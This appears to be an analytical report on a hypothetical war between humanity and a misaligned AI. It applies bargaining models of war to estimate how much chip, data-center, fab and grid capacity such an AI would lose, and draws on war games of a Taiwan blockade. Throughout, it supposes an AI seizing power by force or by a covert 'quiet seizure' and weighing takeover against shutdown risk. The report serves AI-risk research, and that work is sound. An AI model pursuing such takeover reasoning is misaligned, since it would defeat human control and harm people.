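# How much of the world's computing and power infrastructure would survive a war between humans and an AI

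## What has to be estimated, and why it matters for a deal

AI systems run on physical equipment. The largest need great numbers of specialised chips, which sit in data centers, use electricity around the clock and eventually wear out. Only a few factories can make replacements. AI safety researchers worry that a future system could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals humanity does not share, and that such a system might be strong enough to take power by force. If it did so in a war, the fighting could destroy much of the equipment it depends on.

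An AI that expects to beat humanity, but also expects to be left with a wrecked power grid and no chip factories, may do better by taking most of what it wants peacefully and leaving humans the rest. How much it could leave them depends on how much it would lose by fighting. That loss depends largely on how much of the world's computing and power infrastructure would still work when the fighting stopped, and how long repairs would take.

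### The bargaining model of war

The standard tool for thinking about such settlements comes from political science. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the puzzle of why wars happen at all. Both sides lose something by fighting, so both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division the war produced. In Fearon's example, two people bargain over $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less the $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. The set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting is called the bargaining range.

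The same reasoning gives a formula for an AI facing humanity. Let the prize, meaning everything the two sides could divide between them, have size 1. Suppose the AI wins a war with probability p and then takes everything, and otherwise gets nothing. Win or lose, the war costs it c, as a fraction of the prize. Fighting is then worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c = p − c

to the AI. It will accept any peaceful share of at least p − c, which means that humans can keep at most

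1 − (p − c) = 1 − p + c.

If war would cost it nothing, an AI with a 95 percent chance of winning would accept no less than 95 percent of the prize, so humans could keep at most 5 percent. If war would cost it 2 percent of the prize, it would accept 93 percent, and humans could keep up to 7 percent, which is two-fifths more. If the AI is certain to win (p = 1), the term 1 − p is zero, and the cost of war, c, is its only reason in the formula to concede anything. Humans can then keep at most 2 percent if war costs the AI 2 percent, and nothing if war costs it nothing.

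If war costs humans h, fighting is worth 1 − p − h to them, and they would accept any share above that. The human share in a deal therefore lies somewhere between 1 − p − h and 1 − p + c, and c affects only the upper end. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the formal literature, describes the simplest kind of bargaining, in which one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and the other gets the smallest share it would still take over war. If the AI makes the offer, humans get the bottom of the range, which is zero if p is 95 percent and h is at least 5 percent. A high c raises the most that humans could get, but they still have to bargain well to benefit from it.

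The formula also assumes that value is linear in resources, so half the prize is worth half as much to the AI as the whole. Fearon's result needs only the weaker assumption that each side is neutral or averse to risk. An AI with diminishing returns would settle for less than the formula implies. If its value rose with the square root of its share (an invented example), an AI with a 95 percent chance of winning and a 2 percent cost of war would accept about 86.5 percent, and humans could keep 13.5 percent instead of 7. Linearity is therefore a cautious assumption from the human side, unless the AI likes to gamble, in which case humans could keep less than the formula implies. It is also a natural assumption for an AI whose goals have no saturation point. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models the output of a fully productive AI as proportional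 to the resources it holds.

c is also hard to estimate because, as Fearon points out, it measures the cost of war relative to what the sides stand to gain. The same damage therefore gives a smaller c when the prize is larger. For an AI with plans that stretch over centuries, losing half the world's data centers might amount to losing far less than half the prize, perhaps a tiny fraction of it. Damage raises c through the delay it causes and the chance that rebuilding fails altogether, so estimating c takes more than a count of ruined buildings.

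### Conflict between an AI and humanity

The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, carried Fearon's model over to AI. He considers systems with goals that conflict with humanity's, the ability to reason strategically, and a roughly human level of power. Goldstein writes the cost of war a little differently. War destroys a share d of the prize, so fighting is worth p(1 − d). With even odds and a fifth of the prize gone, that is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. For an AI that is nearly sure to win, the two versions almost agree: with p at 0.95 and d at 0.02, humans can keep up to 6.9 percent instead of 7. (His text gives the upper end of the range as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is what war is worth to the other side. The most that the other side would concede is 1 minus that amount, so in the even-odds example the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6.)

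Most of the paper is about why a deal may fail even though a bargaining range exists. The sides may disagree about who would win, since test scores do not translate into odds of victory, and people who regard AI as a docile tool may put the human chance of winning near 100%. AI capabilities keep growing, so humans cannot trust an AI to honor today's terms once it is stronger. Goldstein also thinks AIs and humans would lack what the strategist Thomas Schelling called focal points, the obvious stopping places (a shoreline, the line between soldiers and civilians) that have helped human enemies limit their wars.

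The more the two sides would lose by fighting, the more they can disagree about the odds and still reach a deal. Suppose the AI believes it would win with probability 0.95, while humans put its chances at 0.75. If the AI's loss from fighting, c, is 0.02 and the humans' loss, h, is 0.10, the AI demands at least 0.93 of the prize and humans demand at least 0.15. These demands add up to more than the whole prize, so no deal is possible. If c rises to 0.12, the AI's minimum falls to 0.83, which leaves just enough room for a deal. In general, a deal is possible only if the gap between the two beliefs is no larger than c + h.

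Goldstein sets aside AIs that are dramatically stronger than humans. He argues that strategic models don't apply to them, just as they don't apply to people who step on anthills, because the losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power widens. But an AI, unlike a person stepping on an anthill, needs some of what the conflict could destroy, because its chips sit in buildings that humans own and run on a grid that humans operate. A strong enough AI might still win precisely enough to leave most of this intact, but showing that would take separate evidence about the machines and power lines.

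Mohseni considers the case where the AI no longer needs human labor or institutions. The losses humans can inflict are then their only leverage, and a selfish AI will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if those losses, as a fraction of the AI's output (c), exceed the share of resources humans need. In the function he uses for his computations, that share equals 1 divided by the factor by which AI has raised the productivity of resources in human hands. At a factor of fifty, it is 2 percent, so the difference between a c of 0.01 and a c of 0.03 could decide whether an acceptable settlement exists. He also explicitly assumes that c falls as capability grows, because the same losses are a smaller fraction of a larger output, and he sets it to zero in most of his results.

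How large c must be to keep the peace also depends on what the AI gets from peace, including the risk that humans shut it down if it cooperates. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, assumes that a takeover always succeeds but has a one-time cost to the AI from resources spent, damage and disruption. If an AI values each period's reward at 99 percent of the previous period's and faces a 1 percent chance of shutdown per period, cooperating is worth about 50 periods of reward to it. Taking over is worth about 99 minus the cost, so the AI takes over unless the cost exceeds about 49 periods of reward. With no risk of shutdown, cooperating is worth 100 periods, so the AI does better by cooperating even if a takeover has no cost.

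Other reasons for restraint have nothing to do with damage. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) considers an AI too strong for humans to punish. If people can move to a rival AI's territory, the local AI has to moderate what it takes. If they cannot, a patient AI still gains more from taxing their output every year than from looting it once. An AI that wants goods people have not yet produced may have to pay in advance, since people can threaten to produce only enough to live on. Each of these arguments requires that humans produce something the AI wants. When they don't, as in Mohseni's case, c is again the only remaining reason for restraint.

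### What the AI stands to lose

The equipment falls into two groups. The compute base consists of the installed AI chips and data centers, and the factories and suppliers that make replacements. Chip factories, called fabs, rely on other firms for production machines, silicon wafers and chemicals. The energy base consists of the power stations, grid equipment (transformers, switchgear, high-voltage lines) and fuel supply that keep the compute base running. The two groups depend on each other because data centers need electricity and a damaged grid is hard to repair without electronics.

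Within both groups, stock, the equipment that already exists, has to be estimated separately from flow, the yearly output of new equipment, because losing one has very different consequences from losing the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world has 100 units of AI computing power, fabs add 40 units a year, and a tenth of the stock fails or retires each year. Without a war, the total reaches about 181 units after three years. If a war destroys half the installed stock but spares the fabs, the AI has about 145 units after three years, or four-fifths of what it would have had. If the war spares every data center but halts the fabs for three years, it has about 73 units, or two-fifths. Judged only by the data centers that survive on the day of the ceasefire, the first war would look worse for the AI, even though the second leaves it with about half as much computing power after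 three years.

Recovery time is the time needed to bring a damaged component back to its earlier level. In the war that halves the stock, computing power passes its old level of 100 units during the second year, so the recovery time is under two years. But at the end of that year the AI has about 117 units, instead of the 157 it would have had without the war. Recovery time therefore understates the loss whenever the component was growing.

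### Open conflict and three test cases

Goldstein uses the word war broadly, for any "large-scale, violent, sustained conflict" that a side fights to achieve some goal. Open conflict is conflict of that kind, in which both sides knowingly use force. It leaves out an AI that gains control through persuasion, fraud or hidden access, with no fighting that anyone would recognise as such. Since an AI might well prefer that route, an estimate has to include it for comparison, and three test cases cover the ground:

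- **Quiet seizure.** The AI takes power with almost no physical destruction, perhaps because humans notice too late.
- **Limited war.** The two sides exchange strikes for months with conventional and cyber weapons.
- **All-out war.** The war includes nuclear use and deliberate denial, which means that humans destroy or disable the base in order to keep it from the AI.

These cases differ in weapons, length and intent. Goldstein distinguishes limited from total war by aim. A side in a limited war wants a better position for a later settlement, while a side in a total war wants to incapacitate its enemy completely. He models the choice as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both hold back. A side that expects the other to go all out gets 0.1 by doing the same and nothing by holding back. Expectations can therefore turn a limited war into a total one, and he thinks AIs and humans are especially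 prone to this without focal points. If he is right, all-out war deserves more weight than its extremity would suggest. However, his payoffs are the same for both sides, and their interests in the compute base differ. The AI wants it intact, while humans who expect to lose may want it destroyed. Collateral damage here therefore means any loss to the compute or energy base that the AI would rather have avoided, whoever caused it.

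Each component then needs two figures in each test case. The surviving fraction is the share still usable when the fighting ends, and the recovery time runs from that point. An entry of "0.7, two years" for fabs in a limited war would mean that 70 percent of prewar chip output is still possible at the ceasefire and that two years of repair bring back the rest. The rows are these:

| Component | Stock or flow | What the surviving fraction measures |
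|---|---|---|
| AI chips and data centers | Stock | Computing power that could run if it had electricity |
| Fabs | Flow | Yearly chip output still possible |
| Suppliers to the fabs | Flow | Yearly output of machines and materials still possible |
| Power stations | Stock | Generating capacity still usable |
| Grid equipment | Stock, plus a flow of replacements | Share of the prewar load that the network can still carry |
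| Fuel supply | Stock (mines, wells, pipelines) | Share of prewar deliveries still possible |

There are eighteen pairs of figures, one for each of six components in each of three cases. Each fraction assumes that the other components work. A data center that is intact but has no electricity counts as surviving, because the rows for power already include the outage and counting it again would exaggerate the damage. As a result, no single row gives the AI's usable computing power. If 90 percent of the chips survive but the grid can power only 30 percent of the prewar total, the AI can use only 30 percent until someone repairs the grid.

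Nobody has fought a war like this, so these figures are illustrative judgments, not measurements. Each is only as credible as the reason behind it, which will usually be what a past war, disaster or shortage did to similar equipment and how long the repair took. Readers who disagree with a reason can replace the figure and see how much c changes.

### How an estimate goes wrong at the start

Estimates most often fail because they don't specify a scenario. "Half the data centers would survive" is meaningless unless we know whether the AI took power unnoticed or fought through a nuclear war. The AI's chance of victory, p, also depends on the scenario, so a careless estimator can combine p from one scenario with the cost, c, from another. Suppose a quiet seizure succeeds 90 percent of the time at no cost, and a limited war succeeds 95 percent of the time at a cost of 2 percent. The quiet seizure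 is worth 0.90 to the AI and the war is worth 0.93, so an AI free to choose would go to war, and humans could keep up to 7 percent in a deal. Combining the war's odds with the quiet seizure's cost would wrongly give 5 percent.

Economic loss is also easy to mistake for physical loss. Estimates of what a war would cost are usually in money, and they include lost trade, idle workers and goods that nobody made. A fab that shuts because its customers have stopped ordering counts as a heavy loss in these estimates, although every machine in it works and a new owner could restart it. Conversely, losing a part that costs little compared with the plant around it can keep the whole plant idle until someone builds another. A dollar figure is useful here only once somebody has worked out what broke and how long a replacement takes.

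The formula's c is the cost of war to the AI, which may differ greatly from the cost to humans. Deaths, ruined homes and closed hospitals would dominate any human account of the war, but they count toward c only so far as the AI cares about people or needs them, for instance to staff the fabs and repair the lines. Suppose the AI has a 95 percent chance of victory, and war would cost it 2 percent of the prize and humans 30 percent. Humans could then keep at most 7 percent, but someone who put the human cost into the formula would conclude that they could keep 35 percent. The human cost instead lowers the least that humans would accept, in this case to nothing.

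## How much installed computing power would survive

Analysts have counted AI chips more carefully than any other part of the world's computing hardware, although nobody has a complete register. Chips differ greatly in speed, so the counts use a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). One H100e is the rated computing power of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Newer chips count for more. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100e in *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI.

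### The inventory

By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s (20 million H100e), according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If a chip takes three months to go from sale to service, about 16 million H100e were running by then. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a total of 17.1 million H100e and a growth rate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power is less than a year old, so losing 70 percent would return the world to its level of a year earlier. If growth has continued at the same rate, the stock in late 2026 is nearly three times what it was at the end of 2025.

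An AI could do a great deal with a small part of the world's computing power. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, the most of any AI developer by the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That was about 11 percent of the AI computing power running worldwide, and roughly half of OpenAI's share was enough to serve around a billion users. A war that destroyed nine-tenths of the world's AI chips at that date would have left the winner with about as much computing power as OpenAI had. Such a war would reduce the AI's output and growth, but the AI could probably still run.

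Epoch AI also maps the buildings that hold the chips, using satellite images and permits. In November 2026 its map covered 99 AI data centers with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts (GW) for computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. These sites hold an estimated 45 percent of the world's AI computing power (90 percent confidence interval 30 to 78 percent), according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Much of the rest is probably in sites below 100 megawatts (MW), which are easy to miss. If the missing sites average 50 MW each, there are nearly 400 of them.

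The five largest sites have 28 percent of the power capacity on the list. If they have a similar share of the list's computing power, they hold about an eighth of the world total, or between 8 and 22 percent across the confidence interval. That roughly fits Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which found about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at 13 American sites in November 2025. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The world total, growing 3.3-fold a year, doubles at the same rate, so the largest site's share has stayed about the same.

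AI computing power is much more concentrated by country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that about 72 percent of it since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure less certain, since Epoch AI thinks that the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips reached China illegally through 2025. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. Ownership has little effect on physical damage, but it matters for a quiet seizure, because a handful of firms control most of the machines.

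### Outage and permanent loss

A data center can stop computing while every chip in it still works. It needs electricity, cooling, network links and staff.

Most data centers draw power from the grid and keep diesel generators for emergencies. Epoch AI notes that these generators often match a site's peak demand, but that the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup. A long blackout would idle such a site even if its equipment were undamaged. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and without cooling they shut down within minutes to prevent damage. A site that loses its network links can keep running, but it cannot take work from outside or share a task with other sites. Losing the staff has the slowest effect, as failed parts go unreplaced and the share of working machines falls month by month.

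Repairing any of these can take from hours to many months but doesn't require new chips. Permanent loss means that fire, blast or water has ruined the chips. In Epoch AI's cost model, one gigawatt of computing capacity costs about $38 billion, of which $26 billion goes to servers and networks and $12 billion to the building, land and utility works. An owner whose chips survive in a wrecked building has therefore kept about two-thirds of the investment and can move the chips if another building has room, power and cooling.

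A site with intact chips and a broken cooling plant counts as lost on the day of the ceasefire, but it returns to service quickly, which shortens the overall recovery time.

### The Gulf strikes of March 2026

The clearest evidence from a real war comes from the conflict between Iran, the United States and Israel. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), groups its data centers into regions, including one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Each region has several "availability zones", which are physically separate data centers that back one another up.

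On 1 March 2026 AWS reported a "localized power issue" in one of its Emirati zones, according to a notice relayed in Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026). AWS later said that objects had struck the data center at about 4:30 p.m. local time, causing sparks and a fire. Firefighters cut the power, including the generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn it back on, according to its notice in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Customers also reported outages in a second Emirati zone.

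A day later AWS said drones were the cause. They had directly struck two of its facilities in the Emirates, and a strike near a facility in Bahrain had damaged infrastructure there. The notice appears in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026), and Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) gives the same account. AWS told customers it expected recovery "to be prolonged given the nature of the physical damage involved".

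The strikes took out two of the three Emirati zones at once and impaired one in Bahrain. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this was so disruptive because customers had spread their work across zones on the assumption that only one would fail at a time. TechRepublic's *AWS Data Centers Hit* (2026) reports that dozens of cloud services went down or slowed.

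Service did not come back quickly. On 24 March, w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) cited a Reuters report that drone activity had disrupted the Bahrain region for the second time that month. AWS's public dashboard still listed services there as disrupted, but the company had last updated the entry on 3 March. The listing is therefore weak evidence of conditions three weeks later, though it does show that AWS had not announced a recovery on the dashboard in that time.

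About one-third of the Emirati region had survived on the second day. The damage to three facilities hardly changed the worldwide total. AWS described the damage by facility and by service, so it is unclear how many servers it lost permanently. These were general cloud facilities, and a similar hit on a site built for AI might destroy more computing power because such sites pack more expensive equipment into each building.

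An accidental fire shows the difference between outage and loss more clearly. In March 2021, a fire at the Strasbourg site of OVHcloud, a French cloud company, destroyed one of four data centers and part of a second. The other two had no fire damage but were also offline for days because the whole site lost power. A count of running servers that morning would have put the surviving share at zero, although at least half of the site needed only electricity and checks to restart.

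### Counting sites or counting chips

The number of data centers hit in a war, which news reports would probably give, would be a poor measure of the AI computing power lost. The United States alone has 5,427 data centers, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI. Most of them hold ordinary servers, while the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks hold nearly half of the world's AI computing power. A war could therefore ruin hundreds of data centers but destroy very few AI chips.

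Even a count restricted to AI sites is a misleading measure of surviving computing power, because the sites differ so much in size. Epoch AI estimates that one large Huawei site in China has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest site. If a war destroyed five average sites out of the 99, the world would lose a little over 2 percent of its AI computing power, but losing the five largest would remove about 12 or 13 percent. A count of sites would show 95 percent survival in both cases.

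Counting chips solves the problem of size but creates others. About 4 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running, so a count of existing chips overstates what an AI could use even in peacetime. After a war, many more chips might lack a working building. The fastest AI sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. The Asia Group's *AI & Data Centers* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, cites a Bloomberg report that transformers and switchgear can take three to five years to deliver. The H100e also measures only peak operations per second, and chips scattered across fifty cities cannot easily share a large training run that the same chips could handle in one building.

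The most useful count of surviving computing power weights each site by its computing power and includes only the chips that could run without being moved. This requires data on both buildings and chips, but the public data on buildings covers less than half of the total.

### How long chips last without replacement

If a war also stopped the chip factories, the surviving chips would have to last until production resumed. How long they can last is disputed. AI hardware generally works for several years, and many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service, according to Epoch AI. Installed computing power would be fairly new when the war began, because at 3.3-fold growth a year the average unit is only about ten months old.

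Published measurements mostly record errors, many of which don't destroy a chip. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) covers two and a half years of errors on Delta, a supercomputer that uses three types of Nvidia chip. The chips' memory went more than 30 times as long between errors as the rest of their hardware. The least reliable component was a small built-in processor, new in recent designs, that helps manage the chip. Errors in the links between chips did not always stop a user's work, because the hardware detects a bad transmission and tries again. Using an emulation of larger systems, the paper projects that operators would need 5 to 20 percent extra machines to cover for failures.

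Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 models allows a rough estimate of how many chips fail each year. Over 54 days on 16,384 H100 chips, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, 148 from faulty chips and 72 from the chips' memory. If each of those 220 faults had permanently disabled a chip, about 9 percent of the chips would be lost per year. Some of the chips must have worked again after a restart, so 9 percent is closer to a ceiling than to an average for a well-staffed cluster.

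With no new supply, a fleet that loses a constant share of its chips each year shrinks as follows:

| Share lost each year | Left after 1 year | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 95 percent | 86 percent | 77 percent |
| 10 percent | 90 percent | 73 percent | 59 percent |
| 20 percent | 80 percent | 51 percent | 33 percent |

Meta's figure falls between the first two rows. The last row is a guess at what happens without trained staff, spare parts or steady power. The table assumes a constant failure rate, but old machines usually fail more often than middle-aged ones, so the fifth-year figures may be too high. On the other hand, technicians can strip dead servers for parts, and an AI short of chips could run its chips more gently to make them last.

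Even if wear removed 10 percent of the fleet each year, the loss would be small compared with the growth that a halt in production would prevent. Five years of wear at that rate would remove about two-fifths of the fleet. At the recent pace, manufacturers add more than twice as much computing power in a single year as existed at the start of that year.

### Figures for the three test cases

The estimates for AI chips and data centers assume a working grid and working fabs.

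| Test case | Surviving fraction | Plausible range | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet seizure | 0.99 | 0.95 to 1 | Under a month |
| Limited war | 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.95 | Six months |
| All-out war | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.75 | Two years |

In a quiet seizure, some owners might switch off their machines before they lose control, but an AI that holds the site can switch them on again. The 1 percent loss allows for a few people who notice in time to do serious damage.

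The limited-war figure assumes far more damage than the Gulf strikes caused, because data centers would be central to a war against an AI. It assumes the fighting destroys 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, about as much as the five largest sites hold, and that another 8 percent is idle with repairable faults at the ceasefire. At the prewar rate of growth, manufacturers would replace all 20 percent in about two months. The six-month estimate allows for slow repairs, scarce electrical equipment and buildings that are not ready for new chips.

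The United States and China hold about 82 percent of AI computing power between them. If a third of that survives an all-out war, along with everything in other countries, about 45 percent of the total would remain. The estimate of 0.40 allows for some damage and faults in those other countries. Replacing the lost computing power would take about nine months at the prewar rate of growth, but far more sites would need rebuilding from the ground up, which takes up to two years even in peacetime. The range is wide mainly because it depends on whether humans would bomb data centers on their own soil. If they did not, much of the computing power in the United States could survive a nuclear war fought mostly elsewhere.

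## What would happen to chip factories and their suppliers

The estimates for data centers assumed that factories would keep making chips. A halt in production would stop the growth in AI computing power. Chip production depends mainly on firms in the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Some steps are choke points, meaning only one or a few firms or places can perform them.

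### The steps in making an AI chip

Engineers at Nvidia, AMD, Google and a few other firms, most of them American, first design the circuits with specialised software. The designs are computer files, which are easy to copy, so they would be much more likely than the engineers to survive a war.

A fab then builds the circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Its most important machines are lithography machines, which use light to project the circuit pattern onto the wafer, one layer after another. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds EUV machines. It delivered between 40 and 55 a year from 2021 to 2025. Their mirrors all come from Zeiss, a German firm. Most of the machines that lay down thin films, etch them and check the results come from four firms in the United States and Japan.

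A wafer spends three to four months in the fab and goes through more than a thousand steps. Throughout that time the fab uses electricity, very pure water, chemicals and gases. These include photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern, and helium, which carries heat away from the wafer.

An AI chip combines logic chips, which do the calculating, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed them data quickly. A packaging plant mounts the logic chips and the memory side by side on a common base. A shortage of packaging capacity held back the supply of Nvidia's chips in 2023 and 2024. In October 2025, the Arizona fab of TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms to sell, produced its first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but the wafer still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

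| Step | Where most of the work happens | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | Netherlands (ASML) | All |
| Silicon wafers | Japan (Shin-Etsu, Sumco) | Half |
| Photoresist for advanced chips | Japan | Nine-tenths |
| Advanced logic chips | Taiwan (TSMC) | 62 percent |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung) | Four-fifths |
| Advanced packaging of AI chips | Taiwan (TSMC and partners) | Most |

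The figure for advanced logic chips comes from Bloomberg Economics (2026) and describes factory capacity in 2024. The other shares are rough industry figures. Taiwan's share of AI chips is higher than 62 percent because TSMC makes nearly all the high-end chips that Nvidia designs (*How the Iran war could split the AI boom in two*, a Bloomberg column reprinted in The Star). The main exception is Huawei, which relies on the Chinese chipmaker SMIC.

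How soon the loss of a supplier affects production depends on whether it sells machines or materials. A fab without photoresist stops once its stock runs out, after some weeks or months. If ASML could no longer deliver EUV machines, fabs could keep using the ones they have for years if they got spare parts and service, but nobody could equip a new fab for the most advanced chips.

### Taiwan's dependence on imported fuel

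Almost all published studies of war around chip factories concern China and Taiwan, and none of the studies below involves an AI. They are still the best available guide to how the factories fare under different degrees of force.

Taiwan's chip factories depend on imported fuel. Taiwan imports more than 97 percent of its energy, nearly all of it by sea, and TSMC alone uses roughly a tenth of the island's electricity. In the Taipei Times (2026), the security researchers Jonathan Walberg and Ethan Connell put Taiwan's stocks early that year at 10 to 11 days of natural gas, about seven weeks of coal and about 150 days of oil. Oil cannot easily replace gas in the island's power stations. Gas generates about 43 percent of Taiwan's electricity according to Walberg and Connell, or 50.6 percent according to official figures in the broadcaster SETN's special report *封鎖啟示錄*. A law will raise the minimum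 gas stock to 14 days in 2027, and none of the island's closed nuclear reactors will restart before 2028.

A power shortage in Taiwan would force the government to ration it. *Maritime Protection of Taiwan's Energy Vulnerability* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, lists the military, households and high-end manufacturing as groups that would compete for electricity. An undamaged fab could therefore lose power because the government chose to keep hospitals running.

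### Quarantine

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, defines a quarantine as an operation led by the coast guard and other law enforcement to control traffic in an area, and a blockade as a military campaign to cut that traffic heavily. In the milder of its two quarantine scenarios, China demands customs declarations from cargo ships and tankers, boards those that don't comply, and starts to draw down after about a week. The larger version lasts over two weeks. China doesn't try to seal off the island in either scenario, and CSIS doesn't discuss the fabs. With 11 days of gas in storage, Taiwan could supply the fabs through the shorter quarantine even if no gas arrived. In the longer one, it would have to ration gas unless some tankers got through.

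A Chinese quarantine of Taiwan is more likely in the near term than a blockade or an invasion, according to CSIS's *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan*. The economic damage could be slight. In the closest scenario in Bloomberg Economics' study, tension rises without becoming a major crisis, the world economy loses 0.2 percent of its output in the first year, and there is no chip shortage.

A quarantine aimed at fuel would be harsher. In the summer of 2025, FDD and a research center at a Taiwanese university ran a tabletop exercise, a discussion-based game. FDD's *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (2025) concludes that cutting gas imports to a trickle would halve the capacity of Taiwan's grid. The government would then have to choose between powering public services and industry, and might slowly shut down the fabs. The players didn't estimate how many chips the world would lose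 and, like CSIS, assumed the factories were undamaged.

### Blockade

*Lights Out?*, by Cancian and Heginbotham (CSIS, July 2025), is the most detailed study of a blockade of Taiwan. It is based on 26 war games set in 2028. In most of them, the researchers fixed how far each side would escalate, and in five the players chose. Each turn covered a week, and a model calculated which ships were available, which got through, and how much electricity Taiwan could generate with the cargo that arrived.

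According to CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), if nothing arrived in Taiwan, the coal would be gone by week 9 and electricity production would fall to 20 percent of normal, enough only for emergency services. By week 26, with the oil gone, it would be 16 percent. Walberg and Connell note that chip fabrication would have stopped well before production fell to 20 percent. With bigger stocks and other preparations, Taiwan would still have 80 percent of its electricity in week 8.

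Convoys also change the result. In one game, China attacked ships offshore while the United States and Taiwan escorted them. Electricity fell as low as 35 percent and returned to normal by week 20, but more than a hundred merchant ships were lost. Fabs would probably lose several months of production in such a war. The games did not include direct damage to fabs, and the report on them warns that Taiwan would struggle to keep the power on at all if China bombarded the grid.

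Bloomberg Economics uses a cruder method to estimate the total loss in money. It adds up the effects of the chip shortage, lost trade, and a fall in financial markets. It assumes that industries that need chips cut output in line with the missing supply, as if no product could be made without all its chips. It also assumes that the blockade lasts a year, although it expects a real one to end much sooner.

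| Bloomberg Economics scenario | World output in the first year | Assumed effect on industries that use chips | Assumed state of Taiwan's fabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade lasting a year | Down 5.3 percent | Advanced electronics down 60 percent, others down 30 percent | Cut off, possibly idle, probably intact |
| War lasting a year | Down 9.6 percent ($10.6 trillion) | Outside China, advanced electronics down 75 percent, others down 65 percent | Out of production, with damage possible |

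Bloomberg Economics says that if the fabs survive a blockade intact, recovery could begin as soon as the blockade lifts, but fabs that had stood idle might need months to restart exports.

### Invasion

The best-known war game of an invasion of Taiwan is *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), an earlier CSIS project by the same researchers. They played out a Chinese landing in 2026 two dozen times. China usually failed to take the island, but even then Taiwan was left without electricity and basic services. The game tracked ships, aircraft and troops but included no estimate of damage to fabs.

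Bloomberg Economics discusses how the fabs might be damaged or shut down, but its calculation leaves this out and treats Taiwan's output as unavailable for a year whether or not the buildings survive. It says damage may be unavoidable even with precise weapons, because military targets on the crowded island lie close to economic centers. Cyberattacks could also cut the fabs' utilities, and engineers might refuse to work under siege. The scenario excludes nuclear weapons and strikes on the American or Chinese homeland, so it is closest to the limited war among the three test cases and provides no guidance for an all-out war.

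An invasion could stop chip production without damaging any factories. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) argues that even if an invasion started no wider war, the sanctions that followed would shut down most of the world's AI chip production. That argument applies poorly to an AI that has won the war, because sanctions need governments able to enforce them, and an AI in control of every supplier country would face no sanctions.

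### Earthquakes, a blackout and a fire

Real disruptions show how quickly a fab recovers from different kinds of trouble.

| Event | Damage | Time to recover | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan earthquake, April 2024, magnitude 7.2 | Some wafers ruined at TSMC, no structural damage | Over 70 percent of machines in 10 hours, all by the end of the third day | About NT$3 billion after insurance, 0.4 percent of the quarter's revenue |
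| Taiwan earthquake, January 2025, magnitude 6.4 | Some wafers ruined at TSMC | Days | About NT$5.3 billion after insurance, 0.6 percent of the quarter's revenue |
| Texas winter blackout, February 2021 | Power cut to a Samsung fab | About six weeks | About 71,000 wafers, worth 300 to 400 billion won |
| Fire at a Renesas fab in Japan, March 2021 | About 5 percent of a clean room burned | One month to restart, three months to full output | A month's output, then part of the next two |

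The 2025 earthquake was weaker than the 2024 one but cost TSMC more, because it struck closer to the company's southern fabs. In both cases TSMC lost mostly unfinished wafers. After the 2024 earthquake, the company reported no power cut and no damage to its EUV machines, and it expected to make up most of the lost production within the quarter.

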